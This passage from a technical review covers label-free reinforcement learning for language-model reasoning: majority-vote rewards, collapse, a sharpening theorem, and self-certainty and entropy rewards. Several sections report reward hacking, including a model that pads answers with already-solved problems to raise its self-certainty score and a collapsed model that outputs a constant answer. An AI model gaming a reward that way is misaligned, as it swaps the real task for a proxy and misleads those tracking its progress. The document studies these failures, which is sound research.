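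The third approach was to train on the easiest third of DAPO, selected either by the untrained model's accuracy, which requires gold labels, or by the most common answer's share of the votes, which doesn't. With either selection, training ran for three passes without collapsing and reached about the same accuracy as gold-label training on all of DAPO. Three passes over a third of the problems take about as many updates as one pass over the full set, by which point SRT on the full set had collapsed. The easy third also worked for a second model, Qwen3-14B-Base, although it had been selected using Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results.

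The easier problems may not have removed the cause of the collapse. The internal reward quickly approached 1 and settled around 0.9. At that level, most groups are nearly unanimous, so the model learns little from them. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this is probably why training stayed stable, and say that it could still collapse if continued for longer.

### The same pattern in other models

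He and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with a much smaller model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems using GRPO, with 64 problems per update, eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. At first, majority voting matched or slightly beat gold-label training on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The internal reward then kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell, all within one pass through the data, or about 270 updates. The model was weak to begin with, and its AIME 2024 accuracy stayed around or below 10% with either kind of reward.

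They varied the temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes over the data. This update count can't be compared directly with SRT's peak at 400 to 600 updates because the batch sizes differ. At 64 problems per update, 1,000 updates cover about 64,000 problems, counting repeats, whereas SRT peaked after 6,400 to 9,600.

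Entropy isn't a dependable warning sign. In the run reported by He and colleagues, it fell faster under majority voting than under gold labels, but the collapsed model reported by Shafayat and colleagues had very high entropy because the tokens around its answer were almost random.

Other researchers observed the decline too. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH, the easier set on which SRT had lasted two passes, and the accuracy of the majority vote dropped sharply for all three. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on MATH while its internal reward rose, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward spiked on science questions before its performance fell. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, remained stable with majority voting.

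The evidence from He and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that collapse is inevitable. One of the models they trained on DAPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout the run, and they found no collapse on very small training sets. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still described the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

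### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem that repeated majority-vote updates move all of the model's probability onto the answer that won the first vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), which introduced CoVo, had already argued that the most probable answer's probability goes to 1 whether or not the answer is correct, and He and colleagues add a rate of convergence.

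Take a single problem. Let $\pi_k(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ before update $k+1$, let $\pi(y)$ be its probability afterwards, and let $r(y)$ be its reward. The update should increase the average reward without moving the model too far, so it maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}.$$

The reward $r(y)$ is the same as $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so the two sums can be combined:

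$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The terms $\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their total $Z$ gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*(y)=\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible result of the update.

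With the majority reward, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ for responses that end in the winning answer and 1 for all others. If $p_k$ is the total probability of the winning answer before the update, its probability afterwards is

$$p_{k+1}=\frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p_k}.$$

This update multiplies the odds of the winning answer, $p_k/(1-p_k)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer matches the gold label. The table tracks a problem with $\beta=1$ on which the winning answer starts with a probability of 40%. The last column covers the case where this answer is wrong and the correct one starts at 35%.

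| Idealised updates | Winning answer | Correct runner-up, if the winner is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

If the winning answer is right, the same three updates raise the model's accuracy on the problem from 40% to 93%. Each update multiplies the remaining probability, $1-p_k$, by a factor that approaches $e^{-1/\beta}$, about 0.37 here. This is the geometric rate in the theorem.

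### Where the theorem stops applying

The rate holds for an idealised update that goes all the way to $\pi^*$. In practice, each round of voting is followed by a single gradient step that covers only a fraction of the distance, which He and colleagues call $\eta$ in their proof. Near the end of training, each update multiplies the remaining probability by $1-\eta(1-e^{-1/\beta})$. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 1, halving that probability takes about 110 updates.

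The proof also requires $\eta$ to stay above some fixed positive value. The theorem's stated condition, that the winning answer's probability keeps rising, is weaker because a rising probability could level off below 1. Progress may slow late in training, since at a probability of 0.99 about 92% of groups of eight rollouts are unanimous and produce no update.

The derivation also idealises the KL penalty by measuring distance from the model just before each update, so each update can move the model further. With the usual frozen reference copy and $\beta=1$, the optimum in the example would stay at 0.64 however long training went on. A strong penalty could therefore limit sharpening in a way that the theorem doesn't account for. This makes little difference at SRT's coefficient of 0.001, where the optimum is practically 1, and none in He and colleagues' default runs, which had no penalty.

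The most important assumption is that the winning answer never changes. He and colleagues checked this by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts each. The winning answer stayed the same on all four, and its share of the rollouts rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% in 50 updates. But their usual runs have only eight rollouts per problem. On one of the four problems, the winning answer had a share of 12.7%. At that share, it would be missing from about a third of groups of eight, and some other answer would win and receive the reward.

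In training on many problems, the winning answers did change. Under TTRL, some majority answers went from wrong to right, and when SRT collapsed, the answer 1 replaced the previous winners. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the best or the worst outcomes of majority voting.

The theorem treats each problem separately, although one set of parameters produces the answers to all of them. If every problem converged to its initial winning answer, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the initial label accuracy, and reward accuracy would fall no lower than that. The responses would still look like ordinary solutions, because $\pi^*$ preserves the relative probabilities of all responses that end in the winning answer. A model that writes "espionage" and a boxed 1 does not match these predictions. SRT with fixed labels comes closest to the theorem's assumption because the rewarded answers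 never change, and those runs were stable.

He and colleagues ran another test with fixed rewards. They sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, computed the majority rewards once, and made 1,024 updates without sampling new rollouts for training. The majority reward reached 1, and accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. They take this to confirm that the optimum is reachable. However, a formula for single problems doesn't predict accuracy on test problems, so it can't explain the drop to zero. The main difference from Shafayat and colleagues' stable runs is probably that those used fresh rollouts for every update.

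### Training on one problem at a time

The theorem fits better when the model trains on a single problem. He et al. picked 25 MATH-500 problems at random and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each separately, for 100 updates with eight rollouts. They rewarded the average log-probability of a response's tokens instead of agreement, so these runs test sharpening in general rather than majority voting.

They then checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. On 22 of the 25 problems, training made the model more confident but didn't change whether this answer was correct. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. It was usually correct on the two problems that improved, even though the model's answer before training was wrong. On the problem that got worse,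 it alternated between right and wrong.

Training on one problem can also change the answer to another. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, trained on each alone, and tested the model on the two problems that had improved in the earlier experiment. The model's answers to both went from wrong to right, even though the training had reinforced errors. This is limited evidence, because the model's confidence had tended to favour correct solutions to these two problems in the earlier runs, so sharpening of any kind might have helped. The result still confirms that updates carry over between problems.

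### Time to collapse as a measure of the model prior

Models differ a lot in how long they can train with majority voting before they collapse. When He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on DAPO, it collapsed within 40 updates, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy was close to zero by update 200. Models from the same families with additional fine-tuning lasted longer or didn't collapse during the run. He and colleagues therefore propose using time to collapse as a measure of the model prior, to help developers choose which model to train with gold rewards.

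Their *Model Collapse Step* is the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during training with majority voting. For accuracy to be that low, the vote must be wrong on almost every problem, and hardly any rollouts can give a different wrong answer. They tested the measure on seven models from the OLMo, LLaMA and Qwen families. They also trained each model on DAPO with gold rewards for one pass and recorded the gain on AIME 2024. Models that collapsed later gained more. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 (the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts) and pass@1 did. Guessing on multiple-choice questions can inflate pass@256 but not the Model Collapse Step.

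To reduce the computation the test needs, He and colleagues chose settings that speed up collapse. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 updates, 662 in total. They estimate that the test takes 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion needed to train all seven on gold rewards. Both estimates assume responses of 7,000 tokens. The savings vary widely between models. At 32 problems per update, the model that collapsed after 14 updates trained on only 448 problems, 38 times fewer than in a full pass, while the one that lasted 195 trained on 6,240, less than three times fewer. The test is therefore best at ruling out weak models quickly and saves the least computation on the models a developer would want to keep.

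The sample is also only seven models, and their collapse times fall into two clusters, one from 14 to 22 updates and the other from 112 to 195. A strong correlation could come mostly from the difference between the clusters, in which case it would be little help in choosing between two good models.

He and colleagues describe the measure as needing no gold labels. That is true of the training, but computing reward accuracy requires them. A developer without labels could instead check the votes for the same answer winning on many unrelated problems. That might work about as well, but the published correlations are for the version that uses gold labels.

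## Self-certainty as the only reward

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) replaced the majority vote with self-certainty in a method called Intuitor. In the version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, they claim that Intuitor matches gold-label training in mathematics and transfers better to programming. Other researchers have since trained some of the same models with self-certainty as the reward and seen accuracy fall, in a few runs to zero.

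### The formula

For a response $o$ to a question $q$, the score is

$$\text{self-certainty}(o\mid q)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_i)=-\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\big(|V|\,p_i(j)\big).$$

Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $p_i(j)$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$ at position $i$. The uniform distribution $U$ gives every token a probability of $1/|V|$. A token with less than this probability raises the score, and a token with more lowers it. The inner sum covers the whole vocabulary and gives the token the model generated the same weight as any other. The score is zero if every distribution is uniform, and it has no upper limit.

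Intuitor uses this score in GRPO in place of the gold reward, so a rollout's advantage depends on how its self-certainty compares with its group's average. The optimiser treats the scores as fixed, so it makes higher-scoring rollouts more likely but doesn't adjust the parameters to raise the score of a given text. Zhao and colleagues also tried raising the score directly, and accuracy rose briefly before the model collapsed.

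### Where self-certainty and entropy disagree

Self-certainty and low entropy both measure confidence, but they can rank the same predictions in opposite orders. Take a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.90, 0.098, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.34 | 2.67 |

The first distribution is more confident by entropy. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so the difference between 97% and 90% for the top token matters most. Self-certainty weights all four tokens equally. In the first distribution, each of the three unlikely tokens adds 0.80 to the score and the top token subtracts 0.34. In the second, the two tokens at 0.001 add 1.38 each, so its self-certainty is higher even though its top token is less likely.

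This effect is much larger with real vocabularies. With 150,000 tokens, nearly all of the score comes from tokens the model will almost never write. If half of these tokens became ten times less likely, self-certainty would rise by about 1.15, but the text would stay essentially the same.

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the two rewards partially equivalent because training on either one lowers entropy. However, its proof for self-certainty follows the gradient of the score itself, and Intuitor avoids optimising the score directly. GRPO instead learns from how the rollouts in a group compare, and the example shows that this comparison can depend on which score is used.

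### Results in mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH for one pass, or 58 updates, with 128 problems per update and seven rollouts per problem. They compared Intuitor against gold rewards and majority voting under the same settings. They also trained larger models with adjusted settings. The models solve school word problems in GSM8K, write working programs in LiveCodeBench, and predict the output of a given Python function in CRUXEval-O. The table gives accuracy in percent.

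| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Untrained | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| | Gold | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| | Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| | Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| | Gold | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| | Self-certainty | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
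| Qwen2.5-14B | Untrained | 75.1 | 67.4 | 22.0 | 49.1 |
| | Gold | 91.7 | 75.8 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| | Self-certainty | 92.3 | 77.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 |

In mathematics, the 3B model ended 2 to 3 points behind gold-label training, while the larger models matched or beat gold-label training. After ten updates, which used 1,280 problems, the 3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500. These scores were slightly higher than at the end of training, so all of its gain in mathematics came from those first problems.

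The evidence for better transfer to code is mixed. On LiveCodeBench, the clear advantage seen with the 3B model disappears at 7B and 14B, where the two rewards lead to scores within a point of each other. On CRUXEval-O, the advantage shrinks at these sizes but remains. For OLMo-2-7B, a model from another family, both rewards left LiveCodeBench accuracy at 2.8% and slightly lowered accuracy on CRUXEval-O.

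### Changes in format and length

Some of these gains come from changes in the form of the responses. Before training with Intuitor, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced repetitive nonsense under the chat-style prompt and solved 0.2% of GSM8K. After training, it solved 71.1%, with much shorter responses. The model could not have learned school arithmetic from 58 updates on its own confidence, so it must have had most of this ability already.

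The 3B model's responses grew longer instead, more so than with gold rewards. It often reasoned in plain text before answering in the requested format, even when the prompt asked for the reasoning inside that format. In one LiveCodeBench example from Zhao and colleagues, the untrained model returned only the template's placeholder comment. By update 30, the Intuitor model wrote a plan and a full but incorrect program. In another example, the model trained on gold rewards also returned the placeholder. These are selected examples, but they suggest that Intuitor's advantage on code comes partly from attempting more problems.

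To measure the effect of formatting in mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty and counted correct answers on MATH-500, including those that the usual script misses because they are in the wrong format.

| Updates | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

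Measured accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in the first 20 updates, yet the model solved two fewer problems than before. The whole gain came from formatting. By update 40 it had lost 30 correct answers. (Zhang and colleagues give the last total as 235, but this is the number of wrong answers, which they swapped with the correct ones.)

### Scoring with the current or a frozen model

Zhao and colleagues base their main argument for reliability on which model computes the score. Intuitor uses the model being trained, so the scorer changes with every update. They compared this with scoring by a frozen copy of the starting model, in runs with 224 responses per update.

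With the frozen scorer, the model began to exploit the reward around update 100. After answering the question, it added another problem that was already solved. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. The added text raises the reward because self-certainty is an average over tokens, and easy text raises the average. If a 400-token solution averages 18 and the model adds 200 tokens that average 24, the response's score rises to 20 without any change to the solution.

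The run with the current model as scorer stayed stable. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an evolving scorer prevents this kind of reward hacking, but they don't explain why it would. The current model also gives high scores to text that is easy to predict, so padding raises the average under either scorer.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the protection is incomplete. Even before training, this model tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one. Intuitor, using the current model as scorer, strengthened this tendency until training failed. Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more rollouts per problem. Their prompt for the 3B model also includes an instruction to stop immediately after the boxed answer, which blocks the same exploit.

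### Other rewards and settings

Zhao and colleagues tried several other rewards in place of self-certainty:

- With negative entropy, Qwen2.5-1.5B soon produced the same character for every prompt. Qwen2.5-3B peaked at about the same accuracy as with Intuitor, but then declined steadily over two passes through MATH while Intuitor stayed near its peak.
- The total log-probability of a response made Qwen2.5-3B's responses shrink rapidly, because every extra token can only lower the total.
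- The average log-probability per token removed this bias, but Qwen2.5-1.5B then raised its reward by writing ever longer responses, and training became unstable.
- A random reward of 0 or 1 severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B, so Intuitor's gains don't come from the update procedure alone.

However, self-certainty's advantage over entropy depends on the setup. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which proposes an entropy reward, reports that the two perform similarly on most benchmarks but that entropy does much better on AIME.

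The strength of the KL penalty affected accuracy much more on code than on mathematics. Across four coefficients from 0 to 0.01, the 3B model's accuracy on MATH-500 stayed between 59.8% and 61.8%. On LiveCodeBench, it was 15.3% at a coefficient of 0.005 and 13.0% at 0.01, but at 0 and 0.0001 it was slightly below the untrained model's 9.3%. The transfer to code therefore depended on a setting that a developer couldn't have checked without labelled programming problems.

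Larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate. Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then got worse at $3\times10^{-6}$, the rate listed for the smaller models, but trained stably at $1\times10^{-6}$. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that self-certainty is a weaker signal than a gold reward and more sensitive to choices like the learning rate. Training with self-certainty also requires a model with some initial competence. Llama-3.2-3B without instruction tuning stayed near zero on MATH, probably because it could not handle the chat format.

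### Declines in later experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 7,500 problems, with the same number of problems per update but eight rollouts instead of seven. The table shows the percent accuracy of this model and three others on MATH-500.

| Model | Start | Update 20 | Update 40 | Update 60 | Update 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
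| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, this contradicts Zhao and colleagues, who reported 61.2% after 58 updates and a stable run over two passes. The reason is unclear, partly because their paper is inconsistent about its settings. The main text gives a KL coefficient of 0.005, which Zhang and colleagues also used, but the list of hyperparameters gives 0.0005. The learning rates given in the two places also differ by a factor of ten.

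Only the model specialised in mathematics kept improving, as it had with majority voting. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its stronger knowledge of the subject. For general models, they suggest that improvement depends on entropy before training. They averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions and trained each mixture on self-certainty. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model had an initial entropy of 0.49 or more and improved. The 20% mixture, at 0.44, and the pure instruction-tuned model, at 0.38, gained little or nothing. This doesn't establish that entropy is the cause, because a base model also has more formatting errors to correct. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, however, an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B improved from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH.

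Lu, Yang and colleagues report the steepest declines in accuracy in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026). They used Intuitor to train Qwen3-1.7B for one pass through MATH, with 64 problems per update. Between updates 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero, although Zhao and colleagues had seen the same model improve steadily on the same data.

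The size of the decline is uncertain. Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran each configuration once. They also used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ with half of Zhao and colleagues' batch size, which may have made training less stable. In another of their comparisons, Intuitor fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%. Still, two independent groups found a decline, and He and colleagues saw the same pattern with every internal reward they tried.

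In one control, Lu and colleagues replaced the scores with a reward of 1 for the two most certain rollouts in each group and 0 for the other six. Accuracy still fell from a peak of 75.9% to 6.1%, so the damage doesn't depend on the exact size of the scores. In another, they discarded a random 40% of responses before each update. This slowed the decline, but accuracy still fell from 72.7% to 15.1%. Both controls kept the ranking by self-certainty, which seems to be the problem.

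Their own method, SIF, ranks responses differently. It sorts each response's tokens by certainty, divides them into ten bands and averages the certainty within each band. A response beats another if it scores higher in at least eight bands, and it gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of its competitors. This prevents a response from winning because of a few extremely certain tokens. In the comparison where Intuitor fell by 7 points, SIF fell by 0.7, from 73.4% to 72.7%. However, SIF also beat gold-label training by 3 points on average with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which suggests that they did not tune the other methods very well.

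### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Lu and colleagues use a simple model to prove that training on self-certainty can raise accuracy and later drive it toward zero. In their example, a problem has three possible responses. A common wrong one starts at 80% probability and has the lowest certainty, the correct one starts at 19% and has a higher certainty, and a rare wrong one starts at 1% and has the highest. We assign them certainty values of 0, 1 and 2, in that order. As training proceeds, a parameter $\theta$ grows from zero, and each response's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{\theta\times\text{certainty}}$ and rescaled so that the three add up to 1.

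| $\theta$ | Common wrong response | Correct response | Rare wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

At first the correct response becomes more likely as the common mistake declines. Its probability peaks at about 52%, then falls towards zero as the rare mistake becomes dominant. In He and colleagues' theorem on majority voting, the answer that wins the first vote is the eventual winner. Here the eventual winner is the rare mistake, which starts at 1%, so a vote before training would not predict it.

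Lu and colleagues built the example to behave this way and left out the KL penalty, so the example can't show how often this happens. In a real model, the rare mistake could be repetitive text, since repeated words are easy to predict. In one Intuitor run, the most frequent word in each response made up an average of 9.1% of that response at the best checkpoint and 11.5% at the last.

### Calibration after training

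Zhao and colleagues tested whether correct responses on MATH-500 have higher self-certainty than incorrect ones, and found a clearer separation after Intuitor than after gold-label training. This is related to calibration but weaker. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Self-certainty isn't a probability, and a model can have higher self-certainty on correct responses while being far too confident in both correct and incorrect ones. They also pooled responses to different problems, so the test doesn't show that correct responses score higher than incorrect ones within each problem, as GRPO requires.

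Later results suggest that the separation does not last. Lu and colleagues gave an Intuitor model a problem that requires summing the proper divisors of 284, then summing the proper divisors of the result. At its best checkpoint, the model answered correctly with a self-certainty of 93.7. At the last checkpoint, it computed 284 / 2 = 142 but left 142 out of its list of divisors, confirmed the incomplete list several times, and reached a wrong answer with a self-certainty of 101.6.

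Zhang and colleagues also describe their declining models as overconfident. Their evidence is that words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" fell from 5.4% to 3.4% of Qwen3-1.7B's words over 80 updates. This measures writing style, and neither they nor Lu and colleagues checked how often answers at each confidence level were correct.

More direct measurements exist for models trained on outside rewards. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared confidence with accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks. Fine-tuning on example answers gave well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO made the model overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also found severe overconfidence after training on gold rewards, and traced it to rewarding whole responses for being correct. Rewarding confidence itself probably causes more overconfidence than gold rewards do, since it never penalises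 a confident mistake.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) addresses poor calibration in gold-label training by having the model state a numerical confidence with its answer and adding a *proper scoring rule* to the reward. This score is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct. The method substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high. Computing the score requires knowing whether each answer was correct, so Intuitor can't use it without gold labels.

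## Entropy minimisation and its failure patterns

Intuitor was one of several methods from the first half of 2025 that reward a model for its own confidence. EM-RL and RENT reward low entropy, and RLSC rewards high probability. All three raised accuracy in mathematics without gold rewards, but their main experiments were short, were stopped early or used the test questions for training. In longer runs by other researchers, accuracy usually fell. Some models came to write very short responses and others very repetitive ones, partly because of how the reward combined the scores of individual tokens.

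### Entropy and probability as rewards

Suppose a response has $n$ tokens. At position $t$, the model gives each token $v$ in the vocabulary a probability $p_t(v)$, and then writes the token $y_t$. The entropy at that position is

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two versions of EM-RL. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* proposes RENT, and *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) proposes RLSC.

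| Method | Reward for a response | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| EM-RL-token | Minus the total token-level entropy | $-\sum_t H_t$ |
| RENT | Minus the average token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H_t$ |
| EM-RL-sequence | Log-probability of the response, called trajectory-level entropy | $\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ |
| RLSC | Probability of the response | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ |

Token-level entropy doesn't depend on which token the model draws at a position, but the log-probability does. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever it draws. The log-probability is -0.11 for the likely token and -2.30 for the unlikely one. Its average over many draws is -0.33, the negative of the entropy. For a single response, the log-probability is noisier, and it penalises an unlikely step even if that step is correct.

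Agarwal and colleagues also tested EM-FT, which lowers entropy without reinforcement learning by making the model more certain at each position of a given text. EM-RL, like Intuitor, instead makes texts with better scores more likely.

### Results with 60,000 unlabelled prompts

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and Eurus-2-7B-SFT on 25,000 programming prompts. The reinforcement learning runs used four rollouts per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks.

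| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Gold rewards, RLOO | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Gold rewards, GRPO | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| Agreement between final answers | 40.7 | not applicable |
| EM-RL-token | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| EM-RL-sequence | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-FT | 40.2 | 22.8 |

EM-RL-token scored within about a point of the better gold-label method in both mathematics and programming. EM-FT came close in mathematics with one response per prompt and about a thirteenth of the computation, but it barely improved programming scores.

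These scores provide little evidence about stability, because Agarwal and colleagues stopped every reinforcement learning run early, based on a validation set, and any later decline would not appear in the results. As with SRT, early stopping normally requires some gold labels.

The method helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much less. Its average over the five mathematics benchmarks was 19.6% before training, 19.9% after EM-RL-token, 20.5% after EM-RL-sequence and 25.6% after training with gold rewards. On a task of predicting a particular person's values, the best entropy method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 65.9% to 66.3%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that entropy minimisation depends on a capable model whose confidence tracks correctness, and they recommend it as a baseline for judging how much other training methods add.

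### RENT on the test questions

RENT uses GRPO and, like TTRL, trains on each benchmark's own questions without their answers. The exception is GSM8K, which has separate training and test questions. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* compares RENT with a reward that only checks whether the answer is in the requested format. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent:

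| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Format reward | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| RENT | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

RENT beat the format reward by 2.7 to 11.4 points on the four benchmarks whose questions it trained on, so format alone doesn't explain those gains. On GSM8K, five of the six models finished within a point of their format-only versions. Mistral-7B-Instruct was the exception, reaching 49.2% with RENT and 39.3% with the format reward. Most of the other models had little room to improve on GSM8K because they already scored high. The evidence that RENT helps on new questions, beyond correcting the format, therefore comes mostly from Mistral.

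The RENT experiments also measured how accuracy correlated with confidence in different parts of a response. The correlation was highest for the last few tokens, around the final answer, and low for the early ones. RENT's reward averages over all tokens, so in a long solution most of the score comes from text where confidence is only weakly correlated with correctness.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, suggest why average entropy is a poor summary of a response. A model tends to be confident about the tokens of a calculation even when it is unsure about the step as a whole. In 64 responses to one question, the uncertain stretches came earlier in correct responses (median position 47% of the way through) than in incorrect ones (55%). An average can't separate early exploration from late confusion. They used the timing only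 to choose among finished responses, not for training.

### RLSC and training on a single example

RLSC starts from the probability that two independent responses to a question are identical, word for word. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$, this is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\pi(y)].$$

It is highest when the model always gives the same response. Li and colleagues see this as the principle behind majority voting, but it is stricter, since two solutions with the same final answer and different wording don't count as a match. To raise it, they sample responses and minimise the loss

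$$-\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(y)+\alpha\big)\log\pi(y),$$

in which $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the response's probability when the model generated it, treated as a fixed weight, and $\alpha$ is zero or a small constant.

Li and colleagues trained on the AIME 2024 questions alone, with 16 responses per question, for 10 or 20 updates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME 2024, or four more problems out of 30. On questions it hadn't trained on, it rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500 and from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva Math. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved on most benchmarks but fell from 19.2% to 15.8% on GPQA-Diamond. Li and colleagues had no gold-label run for comparison. They also note that the untrained model often failed to function properly under their direct evaluation, so some of the gain probably comes from fixing that problem.

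They report that setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 improves training, but this nearly removes confidence from the method. A 300-token response with a probability of 0.95 per token has a total probability of about $2\times10^{-7}$. Once 0.1 is added, all 16 responses have practically the same weight. If they come from the current model, as in the published pseudocode, the expected effect of equal weights is zero:

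$$\sum_y \pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The update would then depend mainly on which responses the model happened to produce. If the reported runs used this setting, they are weak evidence that rewarding confidence caused the improvement.

One-shot entropy minimisation uses even less data. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) traces the idea to One-shot RLVR, the experiment with a single labelled problem. A later version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and programming from one unlabelled example and about ten updates. The experiments included a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on decontaminated data to rule out leaked test questions. The paper reports that training amplified tokens that were already probable and suppressed unlikely ones, which it describes as reshaping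 the model's distribution more than learning in the usual sense.

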